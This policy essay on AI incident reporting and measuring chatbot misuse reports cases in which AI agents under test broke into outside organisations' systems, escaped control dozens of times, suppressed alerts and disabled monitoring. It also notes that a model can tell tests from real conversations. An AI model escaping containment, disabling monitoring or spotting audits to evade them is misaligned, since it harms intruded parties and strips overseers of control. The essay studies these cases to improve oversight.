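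It isn't clear that SB 53 required OpenAI to report the break-in at Hugging Face, serious as it was. No one was killed or injured, so it doesn't fit California's definition of a loss of control. It could count as a model deceiving its developer, but only if it showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which lawyers could dispute. A case that OpenAI disclosed in October, in which agents inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring, seems closer to the definition. If OpenAI hadn't disclosed them voluntarily, the state might have received no report of either.

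### The lawsuit and the European inquiries

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. He argues that the company misled the public about safety and tested dangerous models without proper safeguards. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a court to change how OpenAI works and take away any profits from the risky practices. The suit relies on California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not on a failure to report under SB 53.

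According to the complaint, OpenAI officials told Bonta's office that the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Smalley (2026) also reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that the state is seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation. If a court treated 80 incidents as 80 violations, the penalties would total only $200,000, but it could count violations differently and reach a much larger sum. Court-ordered changes and lost profits are likely to matter more to OpenAI.

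The 80 incidents are four times as many as OpenAI had published. OpenAI may have been hiding most of its cases, or the two counts may use different thresholds. For example, one count might include an agent that briefly reached a forbidden website as a loss of control, while the other might exclude it as too minor. Bonta says OpenAI refused to give his office details of all the incidents it knew about, so outsiders can't check. OpenAI replies that it has published a technical report and an independent one, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards, and that every major AI developer has the same problem.

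The European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information in October, after their agents' break-ins. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagreed about whether the AI Act applied, because the Act exempts research and the incidents happened during testing. In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. According to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, people familiar with the matter said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Officially, the Commission says only that it is assessing the companies' replies.

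An investigation could lead to a much larger fine than any under SB 53. For a company with $50 billion in yearly sales, 3% is $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for a single violation.

### Did enforcement punish the harm or the disclosure?

These cases can be read as ordinary law enforcement. AI agents broke into the systems of organisations that had never agreed to take part in a test. If a company's employees had done this, nobody would expect public disclosure alone to settle the matter. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI ignored obvious signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. If a regulator excused every company that admitted an incident, companies would have little reason to build secure test environments.

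Other developers may instead conclude that they should avoid looking for incidents or keep quiet about them. Bonta's complaint uses OpenAI's own publications against it, citing the October disclosure about disabled monitoring and a research report in which OpenAI found that models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable. A company lawyer who reads the complaint might well advise against publishing the next such report.

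The Hugging Face incident is weak evidence that developers get punished for honesty, because the victim had already reported the break-in. OpenAI could have delayed admitting that its models were responsible, but it could hardly have kept the break-in secret. OpenAI would probably have been in more trouble if someone else had traced the attack to it.

Anthropic's case is more worrying. The company searched 141,000 test runs, found three intrusions that had apparently gone unnoticed, published them within ten days of OpenAI's announcement and urged competitors to do the same. If the Commission opens an investigation, Anthropic will be under scrutiny largely because it searched, while a competitor that had the same three intrusions but never looked for them would have nothing to explain. The Commission hasn't fined anyone, though, and it may have good reasons to ask questions, such as finding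 out whether any of the victims were in the EU.

We can't yet tell whether developers have started to disclose less. OpenAI kept publishing for a while after the Commission sent its questions, and the research report that Bonta cites came out about a month after the October disclosure. The California lawsuit was less than three weeks old in early December, too recent to judge its effect. Bonta's claim that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information" may be an early sign that companies will share less with investigators, but companies often resist subpoenas, and this is the state's account.

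A drop in published cases would also be hard to interpret. OpenAI might publish fewer because its agents can no longer reach the internet, because it has raised its threshold for disclosure, or because it has stopped searching old records. To tell which applies, a regulator would need to know how many runs OpenAI reviewed and see the cases it decided not to publish.

### When is silence cheaper?

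Suppose a developer has found an incident that nobody else knows about. If the regulator learns of it, the developer will pay a $10 million penalty and lose another $1 million to bad publicity. Disclosure therefore costs $11 million, while silence costs that much only if the incident comes out anyway. A developer that cares only about money will stay silent unless discovery is certain.

The law can change this by waiving the penalty for developers that disclose, adding a penalty for concealment, or doing both. The table uses an extra $30 million penalty for concealment.

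| Rule | Cost of disclosing | Cost of silence if the incident comes out | Disclosure is cheaper if the chance of discovery is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary penalty only | $11 million | $11 million | 100% |
| Extra penalty for concealment | $11 million | $41 million | 27% |
| No penalty for those who disclose | $1 million | $11 million | 9% |
| Both | $1 million | $41 million | 2.4% |

Immunity helps a lot in this example, but it doesn't work if outsiders have almost no chance of finding the incident. The three intrusions that Anthropic found may have been in that position. None of these rules gives a developer a reason to search in the first place, either, because a developer that hasn't found an incident can't be guilty of concealing it. (Real developers also care about their reputation and about safety, which may be why Anthropic disclosed its incidents without any promise of immunity.)

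### Aviation's confidential reports

In Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, this conflict between learning and punishment is a central concern. The paper compares incident reporting in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. It describes each reporting system by seven features:

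- whether its goal is learning or accountability
- who sends and receives reports
- whether it covers safety, rights or security
- whether it covers only actual harm, or also near misses and hazards
- whether reporting is voluntary or mandatory
- who knows the reporter's identity
- what the recipient does with a report

Wei and Heim conclude that reporting systems designed for both learning and accountability are rare in practice, because each goal calls for a different design. People won't volunteer their mistakes to an agency that may fine them. Wei and Heim suggest running separate systems, such as a voluntary one for learning and another that can lead to audits.

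The three AI incident laws don't separate receiving reports from enforcement very well. The EU's AI Office both receives reports and investigates companies. New York's financial regulator will receive reports and can also enforce the law. California's developers report to the Office of Emergency Services, but the state can share those reports with other agencies, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, which keeps them from journalists but doesn't give the developer immunity.

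Aviation keeps reporting more separate from punishment. Since 1976, the space agency NASA has run a confidential reporting system for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation. A pilot who flies at the wrong altitude can report this to NASA, which removes the pilot's name before sharing the report. The FAA can't use the report to punish the pilot, unless it concerns an accident or a crime.

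If the FAA learns of a pilot's mistake from a source other than the pilot's report, it can still record a violation. But it will waive the fine or licence suspension if the mistake was inadvertent, the pilot reported it within ten days, and the FAA hasn't found the pilot in violation in the previous five years.

Pilots can abuse the system by reporting every doubtful flight as insurance, much as banks file doubtful reports to avoid fines. This does little harm as long as analysts know about it. NASA warns against inferring how common a problem is from the number of reports about it.

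The aviation reporting system would need changes before it could work for AI. It protects individual pilots, while most AI incident reports come from companies. If a company got immunity for whatever it reported, it could test models carelessly, report each break-in within ten days and never pay for the damage. The rule that limits repeated waivers would prevent this, but it would also give a developer like OpenAI, with 19 published cases in a year, little reason to report most of them. A regulator could instead offer immunity for near misses and require developers to compensate anyone they harmed.

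Pilots also have a stronger reason to report, because air traffic controllers may well have seen the mistake on radar. Few AI incidents have an independent witness of this kind.

### Keeping reports out of court

Another way to encourage disclosure is to stop people from using reports in lawsuits. The National Transportation Safety Board, for example, investigates plane crashes, but American courts can't admit its accident reports as evidence in suits for damages. Investigators can therefore write freely about what went wrong, and victims can still sue using other evidence.

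A developer could abuse this protection by putting its most damaging documents into a report to hide them from a court. To prevent this, the law should protect only the report, not the logs, emails and test results behind it. Hugging Face, for example, should be able to obtain the records of an attack on its servers even if the developer has described the attack in a confidential report.

A rule like this wouldn't have stopped most of California's case. The complaint quotes material OpenAI published on its website, and an attorney general who wants to change a company's behaviour isn't suing for damages. Extending the rule to public statements would go too far, because the state also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public, and a court can't judge that without reading what the company said.

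### Penalties for failing to look

Immunity and confidentiality help only after a developer has found an incident. To make developers search, a regulator could penalise them when outsiders reveal an incident that reasonable monitoring would have found earlier. American law on child abuse material has no such penalty.

It is hard to decide what monitoring is reasonable. If the standard is vague, developers may buy software that flags everything and file the results unread, as Amazon did, while a precise standard may lead them to do only what it requires and ignore other problems. Developers can also use a duty to search as an excuse to read more of users' private conversations.

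This last objection is much weaker when a developer tests its own models. Test runs like the ones Anthropic reviewed don't normally contain customers' conversations, so a regulator could require developers to review all of them without much loss of privacy. It makes sense to start with this duty and treat searches of users' chats as a separate, harder question.

### Auditors, employees and outsiders

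Audits can reveal that a developer isn't looking for incidents. An auditor could ask which test runs the developer reviewed, which cases it found and why it decided not to report some of them. New York considered requiring outside audits, but the final RAISE Act includes neither that requirement nor whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

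OpenAI commissioned an independent report on the Hugging Face incident, and such reports are useful. But a developer that chooses and pays its auditor can pick a friendly one or leave its riskiest tests out of the contract. The regulator should therefore choose the auditor, or at least decide what the audit covers. Audits also need to be regular, as the English police and American campus figures suggest.

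SB 53 protects some employees who report safety problems. They can reveal an incident that managers are hiding, or a decision not to search like the one an Apple executive described in a private chat, but they can't reveal an incident that nobody has found. An employee in a dispute with the company might exaggerate, so an investigator should check a complaint against the company's records before treating it as an incident. Managers might use an internal hotline to find out who is complaining, so employees also need a way to report outside the company.

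Members of the public can also report incidents under both state laws. Wei and Heim recommend using several channels, since different people know about different incidents. The FAA runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for groups such as pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers. In a study of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft, staff of the FAA's air traffic organisation supplied 7% of all reports and added information to another 7% that also came from other sources.

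Channels for reporting AI incidents should accept reports from the organisations that agents break into. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion into its systems before OpenAI had said anything in public. A competitor could file false accusations through a public channel, so the state would have to ask for evidence, such as server logs. If a victim doesn't know which company's model attacked it, the state could ask every large developer to search its test records for the victim's address. This would also show which developers keep records good enough to search.

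## Estimating misuse without relying on report counts

A developer can estimate how common misuse is by drawing conversations at random and checking how many break its rules. The estimate doesn't depend on which cases its monitoring flags or its staff report. Social media companies have published estimates like this for years, and at least one AI developer already samples conversations for other purposes.

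### Random samples at YouTube, Meta and OpenAI

YouTube estimates a "violative view rate", the share of views that go to videos that break its rules, excluding spam. Google's *Transparency Report* explains that YouTube samples views, sends the videos to reviewers and calculates the rate from their decisions. The rate fell from 0.63–0.72% at the end of 2017 to 0.08–0.09% at the end of 2024.

Meta also samples views on Facebook and Instagram, so a post viewed a million times is a million times as likely to enter the sample as a post viewed once. Facebook (2019) compares the result to the concentration of a pollutant in the air. In the second quarter of 2026, rule-breaking nudity and sexual activity made up 0.07–0.08% of views on Facebook, and violent and graphic content made up 0.20–0.21%, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

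When a company gets better at detection, it removes more posts, but prevalence should fall because fewer people see them. Facebook (2021) called prevalence its most important metric for a similar reason. It said its other headline figure, the share of removals it made before any user complained, "doesn't tell us what we are missing". Pinterest has estimated prevalence daily for more than a year. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) found that prevalence there correlates only weakly with confirmed user reports.

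People still have to judge the content in a random sample, so the estimate can change when the reviewers or the rules change. On Instagram, measured prevalence of nudity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes this to better training for the reviewers who label the samples. YouTube reports that stricter rules on gambling videos slightly raised its rate in 2025, and a company could just as easily lower its rate by loosening its rules.

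Facebook's latest figure for the prevalence of nudity may have a similar problem. It fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% in the first half of 2026, which Meta attributes to language models that caught more violations. But Meta said in March that it would also start using AI to measure prevalence, so part of the drop may come from the change in measurement.

For a chatbot, sampling conversations makes more sense than sampling views, because most conversations have only one reader. The developer also has to decide how to count requests that the model refused. It could publish two rates, one for conversations in which a user asks for forbidden help and one for conversations in which the model gives it.

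In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* estimated that in a given week 0.07% of active users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% may be unusually attached to ChatGPT. These people are in distress and aren't misusing anything, but misuse is similarly rare and hard to recognise. OpenAI warns that its estimates "may change materially", and doesn't say how many conversations it sampled or how it chose them. The rate also depends on the unit counted, since signs of psychosis or mania appear in 0.01% of messages, a seventh of the rate for users.

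A better-documented sample comes from OpenAI, which draws 100,000 conversations at random for each month to study what people use ChatGPT for, according to its *Download data and methodology*. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* extends the series to September 2026. This sample would be a poor guide to misuse as it stands, because OpenAI leaves out banned users, deleted conversations and everyone who has opted out of sharing data for training. Misuse is probably overrepresented in all three. OpenAI could presumably draw a second sample that includes at least the banned users.

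### What 100,000 conversations can reveal

Suppose a developer samples 100,000 conversations and finds 30 violations, an estimated prevalence of 0.03%. The count in another sample of the same size would differ by chance, but would usually be within about 11 (twice the square root of 30) of the first. The true rate is therefore probably between 0.02% and 0.04%, or 200,000 to 400,000 cases in a billion conversations. The developer would have to sample four times as many conversations to halve the width of this range.

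If the sample contains no violations, prevalence could still be as high as about 3 ÷ 100,000, or 0.003%, by the same arithmetic as for companies that report none. That allows up to 30,000 cases in a billion conversations. This result would be reassuring for spam, but we would learn almost nothing from it about help with biological weapons.

Grave misuse can easily be rarer than this. If one conversation in 10 million involves a serious plan to kill people, a billion conversations contain 100 such plans, and a sample of 100,000 has a 1% chance of including one. The developer would have to sample 300 million conversations to expect 30 cases. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe the same limit in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, which reports research at OpenAI on how often models, not users, misbehave. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations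 and note that a failure that happens once in 10 million is unlikely to appear in a sample of a million.

In Meta's most serious categories (child exploitation, terrorist propaganda, suicide and self-injury, and illegal sales of guns and drugs), samples often contained too few violations for an estimate, and sometimes none. *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2019 Edition* (Rosen, 2019) could therefore give only an upper limit of 0.04% of views for each. Meanwhile, Facebook's removals for child nudity and exploitation had doubled in half a year, from 5.8 million to 11.6 million pieces of content. Rosen credits better matching of known material, but the sample was too small to rule out a real increase.

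One remedy is to sample suspicious items more often and then correct for the oversampling. Dobi and colleagues use risk scores from Pinterest's moderation software to set each item's chance of entering the sample. They then give less weight to items that were more likely to be chosen. Sampling this way raised the share of violations in the sample 6- to 11-fold in three policy areas, so Pinterest learned more from the same number of labels.

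The invented example below applies a simplified version of the method to a billion conversations, which software has divided into a small suspicious group and a large ordinary one.

| | Suspicious | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 10 million | 990 million |
| Conversations sampled | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Violations found | 50 | 1 |
| Conversations that each sampled one represents | 200 | 19,800 |
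| Estimated violations | 10,000 | 19,800 |

The estimate for the suspicious group is fairly good, but two thirds of the estimated total of 29,800 comes from a single conversation in the ordinary group. If the developer had not happened to draw that conversation, the estimated total would have been 10,000. Weighted sampling therefore helps much more with misuse that the software flags as suspicious than with misuse it misses.

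### When the judge makes mistakes

Having people read 100,000 conversations a month is expensive, so a language model usually labels them. When violations are rare, false alarms can far outnumber them, as they did in Amazon's scan. If the sample contains 30 violations, and the model detects 90% of them but also flags 0.1% of harmless conversations, it will flag 27 violations and about 100 harmless conversations. Measured prevalence will be 0.127%, about four times the true rate of 0.03%.

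Dobi and colleagues describe a standard correction:

true prevalence = (measured prevalence − f) ÷ (s − f)

Here s is the labelling model's sensitivity and f is the share of harmless conversations it flags. In the example, (0.127% − 0.1%) ÷ (90% − 0.1%) gives 0.03%, the true rate. But a small error in f can make the estimate badly wrong. A developer that believed f was 0.12% instead of 0.1% would get about 0.008%, roughly a quarter of the true rate. When violations are this rare, it is safer to have people check the 127 flagged conversations. They would remove the false alarms, though they wouldn't find the three violations the model missed.

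Even a careful human would miss some misuse. A request for a realistic phishing email looks the same whether it comes from a criminal or from a company training its staff. A random sample can measure only the misuse that a judge can recognise from the conversation, so its estimate of disguised misuse is closer to a minimum.

### Planted tests

An auditor can measure sensitivity directly by submitting known violations and counting how many the developer flags. If monitoring flags 140 of 200 planted requests, its sensitivity for requests like these is about 70%, give or take 6 percentage points. The auditor can also find unmonitored products by sending the same requests through each of the developer's products.

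Sensitivity, the share of actual cases that a developer flags, is the hardest figure to get when estimating the number of cases from a report count. If a developer has a sensitivity of 0.7, reports everything it flags, and 900 of its reports are correct, there were about 900 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1,290 cases on the services it monitors.

The main weakness of this method is that the tests may not resemble real misuse. Auditors tend to write clear violations, while experienced abusers use slang or split a request into harmless-looking pieces. If sensitivity to real misuse is only 30%, the developer had 3,000 cases, more than twice the estimate of 1,290.

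Software may also recognise the tests. Williams and colleagues asked a model to tell ordinary safety and capability tests from real ChatGPT conversations. It labelled at least 98.9% of the records from each type of test as tests, but only 5.4% of the real conversations. A developer that wanted a good result could use such a model to find planted requests and flag them all. Auditors should therefore base their tests on real cases and spread them over accounts with an ordinary history. They should also check why each account was flagged, because a developer may ban a test account for a fake name without detecting the planted requests.

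Tests with images of child abuse are much harder to arrange, since possessing the images is a crime. Developers in the United States risk prosecution if they test whether their own models can produce CSAM. Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* describes a Stanford proposal to protect such tests by law, and in its *Child Protection Blueprint*, OpenAI asks US states to similarly protect good-faith prevention work.

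Britain has gone further with its Crime and Policing Act, which became law in April 2026. The Act lets the government permit chosen organisations to possess AI image generators made for child abuse in order to test what the generators can do, according to the *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*. But such tests don't measure whether a developer notices an abusive upload. To test that, an auditor would have to send the developer an abusive picture.

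The auditor may be able to test hash matching legally by adding the fingerprint of a harmless photograph to the list of known images and then uploading that photograph. This would show whether the developer scans uploads and compares them with the list. It couldn't test the classifiers that look for new images, and the developer would have to stop the resulting reports before they reached NCMEC.

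### Estimating from overlap

When two sources find cases independently, their overlap indicates how many cases both missed. Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake.

Say a developer's monitoring finds 200 cases of misuse in a year, and tips from the police, victims and other outsiders reveal 50. Ten cases are in both groups. The tips work as a test of the monitoring, which found 10 of the 50 cases, so its sensitivity is about 20%. If the 200 cases it found are 20% of the total, the total is

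200 × 50 ÷ 10 = 1,000.

The two sources together found 240 different cases, which leaves about 760 that neither found. This estimate is rough because only ten cases appeared in both sources. The monitoring's true sensitivity could plausibly be from 11% to 33%, so the total could be between about 600 and 1,800.

The method can fail badly when both sources find the same easy cases. Imagine that there are really 2,000 cases. In 250 of them, careless users post about what they did under their own names. In the other 1,750, the users hide so well that neither monitoring nor outsiders find any of them. Monitoring catches 80% of the careless users, which is 200, and outsiders report 20% of them, which is 50. We would then expect 250 × 80% × 20% = 40 cases in both groups, and the formula gives

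200 × 50 ÷ 40 = 250.

That is the number of careless users. The formula misses the other 1,750 cases completely, and the large overlap makes the monitoring look excellent.

The estimate can also be too high. If monitoring mostly finds abusive images while outsiders mostly report scams, the small overlap will inflate the estimate even if both detect those cases well. Missed matches have the same effect, and they are likely when scam victims can't say which account wrote to them. Estimating each type of misuse separately is safer, provided both sources sort cases the same way. This would be difficult with OpenAI's European transparency data, because OpenAI lists outside complaints under the category the complainant chose, even when its reviewers decided a different one applied.

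A random sample is a much better second source, because easy cases are no more likely to enter it than hard ones. If a sample contains 30 violations and monitoring had already flagged 12 of them, monitoring's sensitivity is about 40%, with a plausible range of 25% to 58%. This estimate still leaves out violations that the judges can't recognise, and the sample will contain too few cases of the rarest misuse. For most other kinds, random sampling is the best method here, because the same sample gives both prevalence and sensitivity.

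### What to publish beside a count

Most developers will keep publishing report counts, and regulators will keep asking for them. Six other figures would make those counts much easier to interpret.

| What to publish | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| Volume of use, in conversations or uploads | A count can double because use has doubled |
| Coverage of each product | A low count may mean that the developer monitors little |
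| Dates of changes to detection tools and filing thresholds | A jump just after a change may have nothing to do with users |
| Precision after human review | Readers can subtract the false reports |
| Source of detection, such as hash matching, classifiers, users or the police | A developer that learns of most cases from outsiders is probably missing many |
| The count an unchanged detector would have produced | Readers can compare two periods on equal terms |

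Suppose a developer files 1,000 reports in the first half of a year and 3,000 in the second, after introducing a new classifier. It also runs the old classifier on activity from the second half and finds that it would have filed 1,200 reports. So 1,800 of the 2,000 extra reports come from the new classifier. If usage also grew by 50%, the old classifier would have produced 1,500 reports at a constant rate of misuse. It produced only 1,200, so the rate appears to have fallen by about 20%.

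Abusers can spoil this comparison by learning to avoid the old classifier, which would then find less even if misuse stayed the same. The developer should therefore replace the reference classifier every few years, and run the old and new ones together for a period. Meta did something similar when it changed how it counted content that both its software and its users had found. Its *Corrections and adjustments* page links to a comparison of the old and new methods for the last two quarters of 2022.

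That change also illustrates a problem with recording the source of detection. Meta used to count such content as its own find if its software had detected it first, and now counts it as a user report. A separate category for these cases would be more useful, because readers could then make the overlap estimate themselves.

The choice of denominator matters when measuring precision. Meta wrote in March 2026 that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all the content people produced in a quarter. Hardly any content breaks the rules, so that figure would stay small even if most removals were mistakes. Meta's newer figure, the share of removals that were correct, is more informative. It averaged about 91% on Facebook, which means roughly one removal in eleven was wrong.

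Outsiders should check these figures too. An auditor concluded in May 2022 that Meta's enforcement figures for the last quarter of 2021 were fairly stated, according to Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022). But the auditor judged them by specified criteria, so the audit doesn't establish that those criteria were right. The statistician Arnold Barnett called YouTube's method "thoroughly sensible" (Barnett, 2021, in *YouTube’s Violative View Rate Methodology*), though Google had hired him to review it.

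### Privacy, cost and help for abusers

Random sampling means the developer examines conversations of people nobody suspects of anything. To reduce this intrusion in its monthly sample, OpenAI removes personal details and the link to the account before a language model labels the messages, and no researcher reads them. It also adds random noise to the published statistics so that they reveal almost nothing about any one person.

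This works well for common topics such as homework, but less well for misuse. Noise that hardly affects a count of 30,000 can make a count of 30 useless. Somebody also has to measure how often the labelling model is wrong. OpenAI tests its labels on WildChat, a public collection of chats whose users agreed to share them, but people planning crimes are unlikely to volunteer theirs. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), which proposes a way to detect psychological risks in chatbot conversations, also favours synthetic and public data over routine reading of private chats. But it warns that a detector's estimated probabilities may not carry over to real traffic. As the earlier example showed, an error of 0.02 percentage points can change an estimate of rare misuse by a factor of four.

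It therefore seems necessary for people to read some flagged conversations, with names removed. In the example they would read 127 out of 100,000, far fewer than a developer's reviewers presumably read already. But if a sampled conversation describes an attack planned for tomorrow, a developer that has deleted the link to the account can't warn anybody. It could instead keep the link for a few days and allow access only in an emergency, though this would reduce privacy somewhat.

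Cost is a weaker objection, at least for large developers. Dobi and colleagues found that labeling with language models costs about 95% less than using human reviewers, with similar accuracy, and Pinterest now labels more than a million items a day. A small developer could limit the cost by drawing one sample a year.

Published figures can also help abusers, for example by revealing that a developer doesn't monitor a certain product. Pinterest keeps its actual prevalence levels confidential and publishes only relative changes, which also prevents outsiders from comparing it with other platforms. But an overall rate gives abusers little help, because knowing that 0.08% of views break the rules doesn't show anyone how to evade a filter. YouTube and Meta have published their rates for years. Details such as exact thresholds and the sensitivity of each tool are more dangerous. A developer could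 give those to the regulator and publish coverage only as a range for each broad type of product.

### Models that people run themselves

These methods don't work for open-weight models that people run on their own computers, because the developer has no conversations to sample. The gap is serious because, according to Tech Policy Press, people make many AI-generated abuse images with open-source models.

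Researchers can at least test what a downloadable model does when asked. Williams and colleagues had three OpenAI models answer 100,000 conversations from WildChat. For most types of misbehaviour, the rates they found were within a factor of three of those on ChatGPT. Anyone could run the same experiment on a model they have downloaded. But it would measure how the model responds to ordinary people, and people who download a model for abuse may choose one that lacks safeguards or retrain one to remove them.

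Companies that run open-weight models for customers can sample their own traffic, as other developers do. For privately run copies, we have to rely on evidence from outside the model, such as images that hotlines and police find, or victim surveys for the few kinds of misuse that victims can recognise. Police could also draw a random sample of the AI-generated images they seize and try to identify the model behind each. That would give each model's share of the seized images, but not the share of its users who make such images. A regulator's table of misuse rates should list privately run models as "unknown", not zero.
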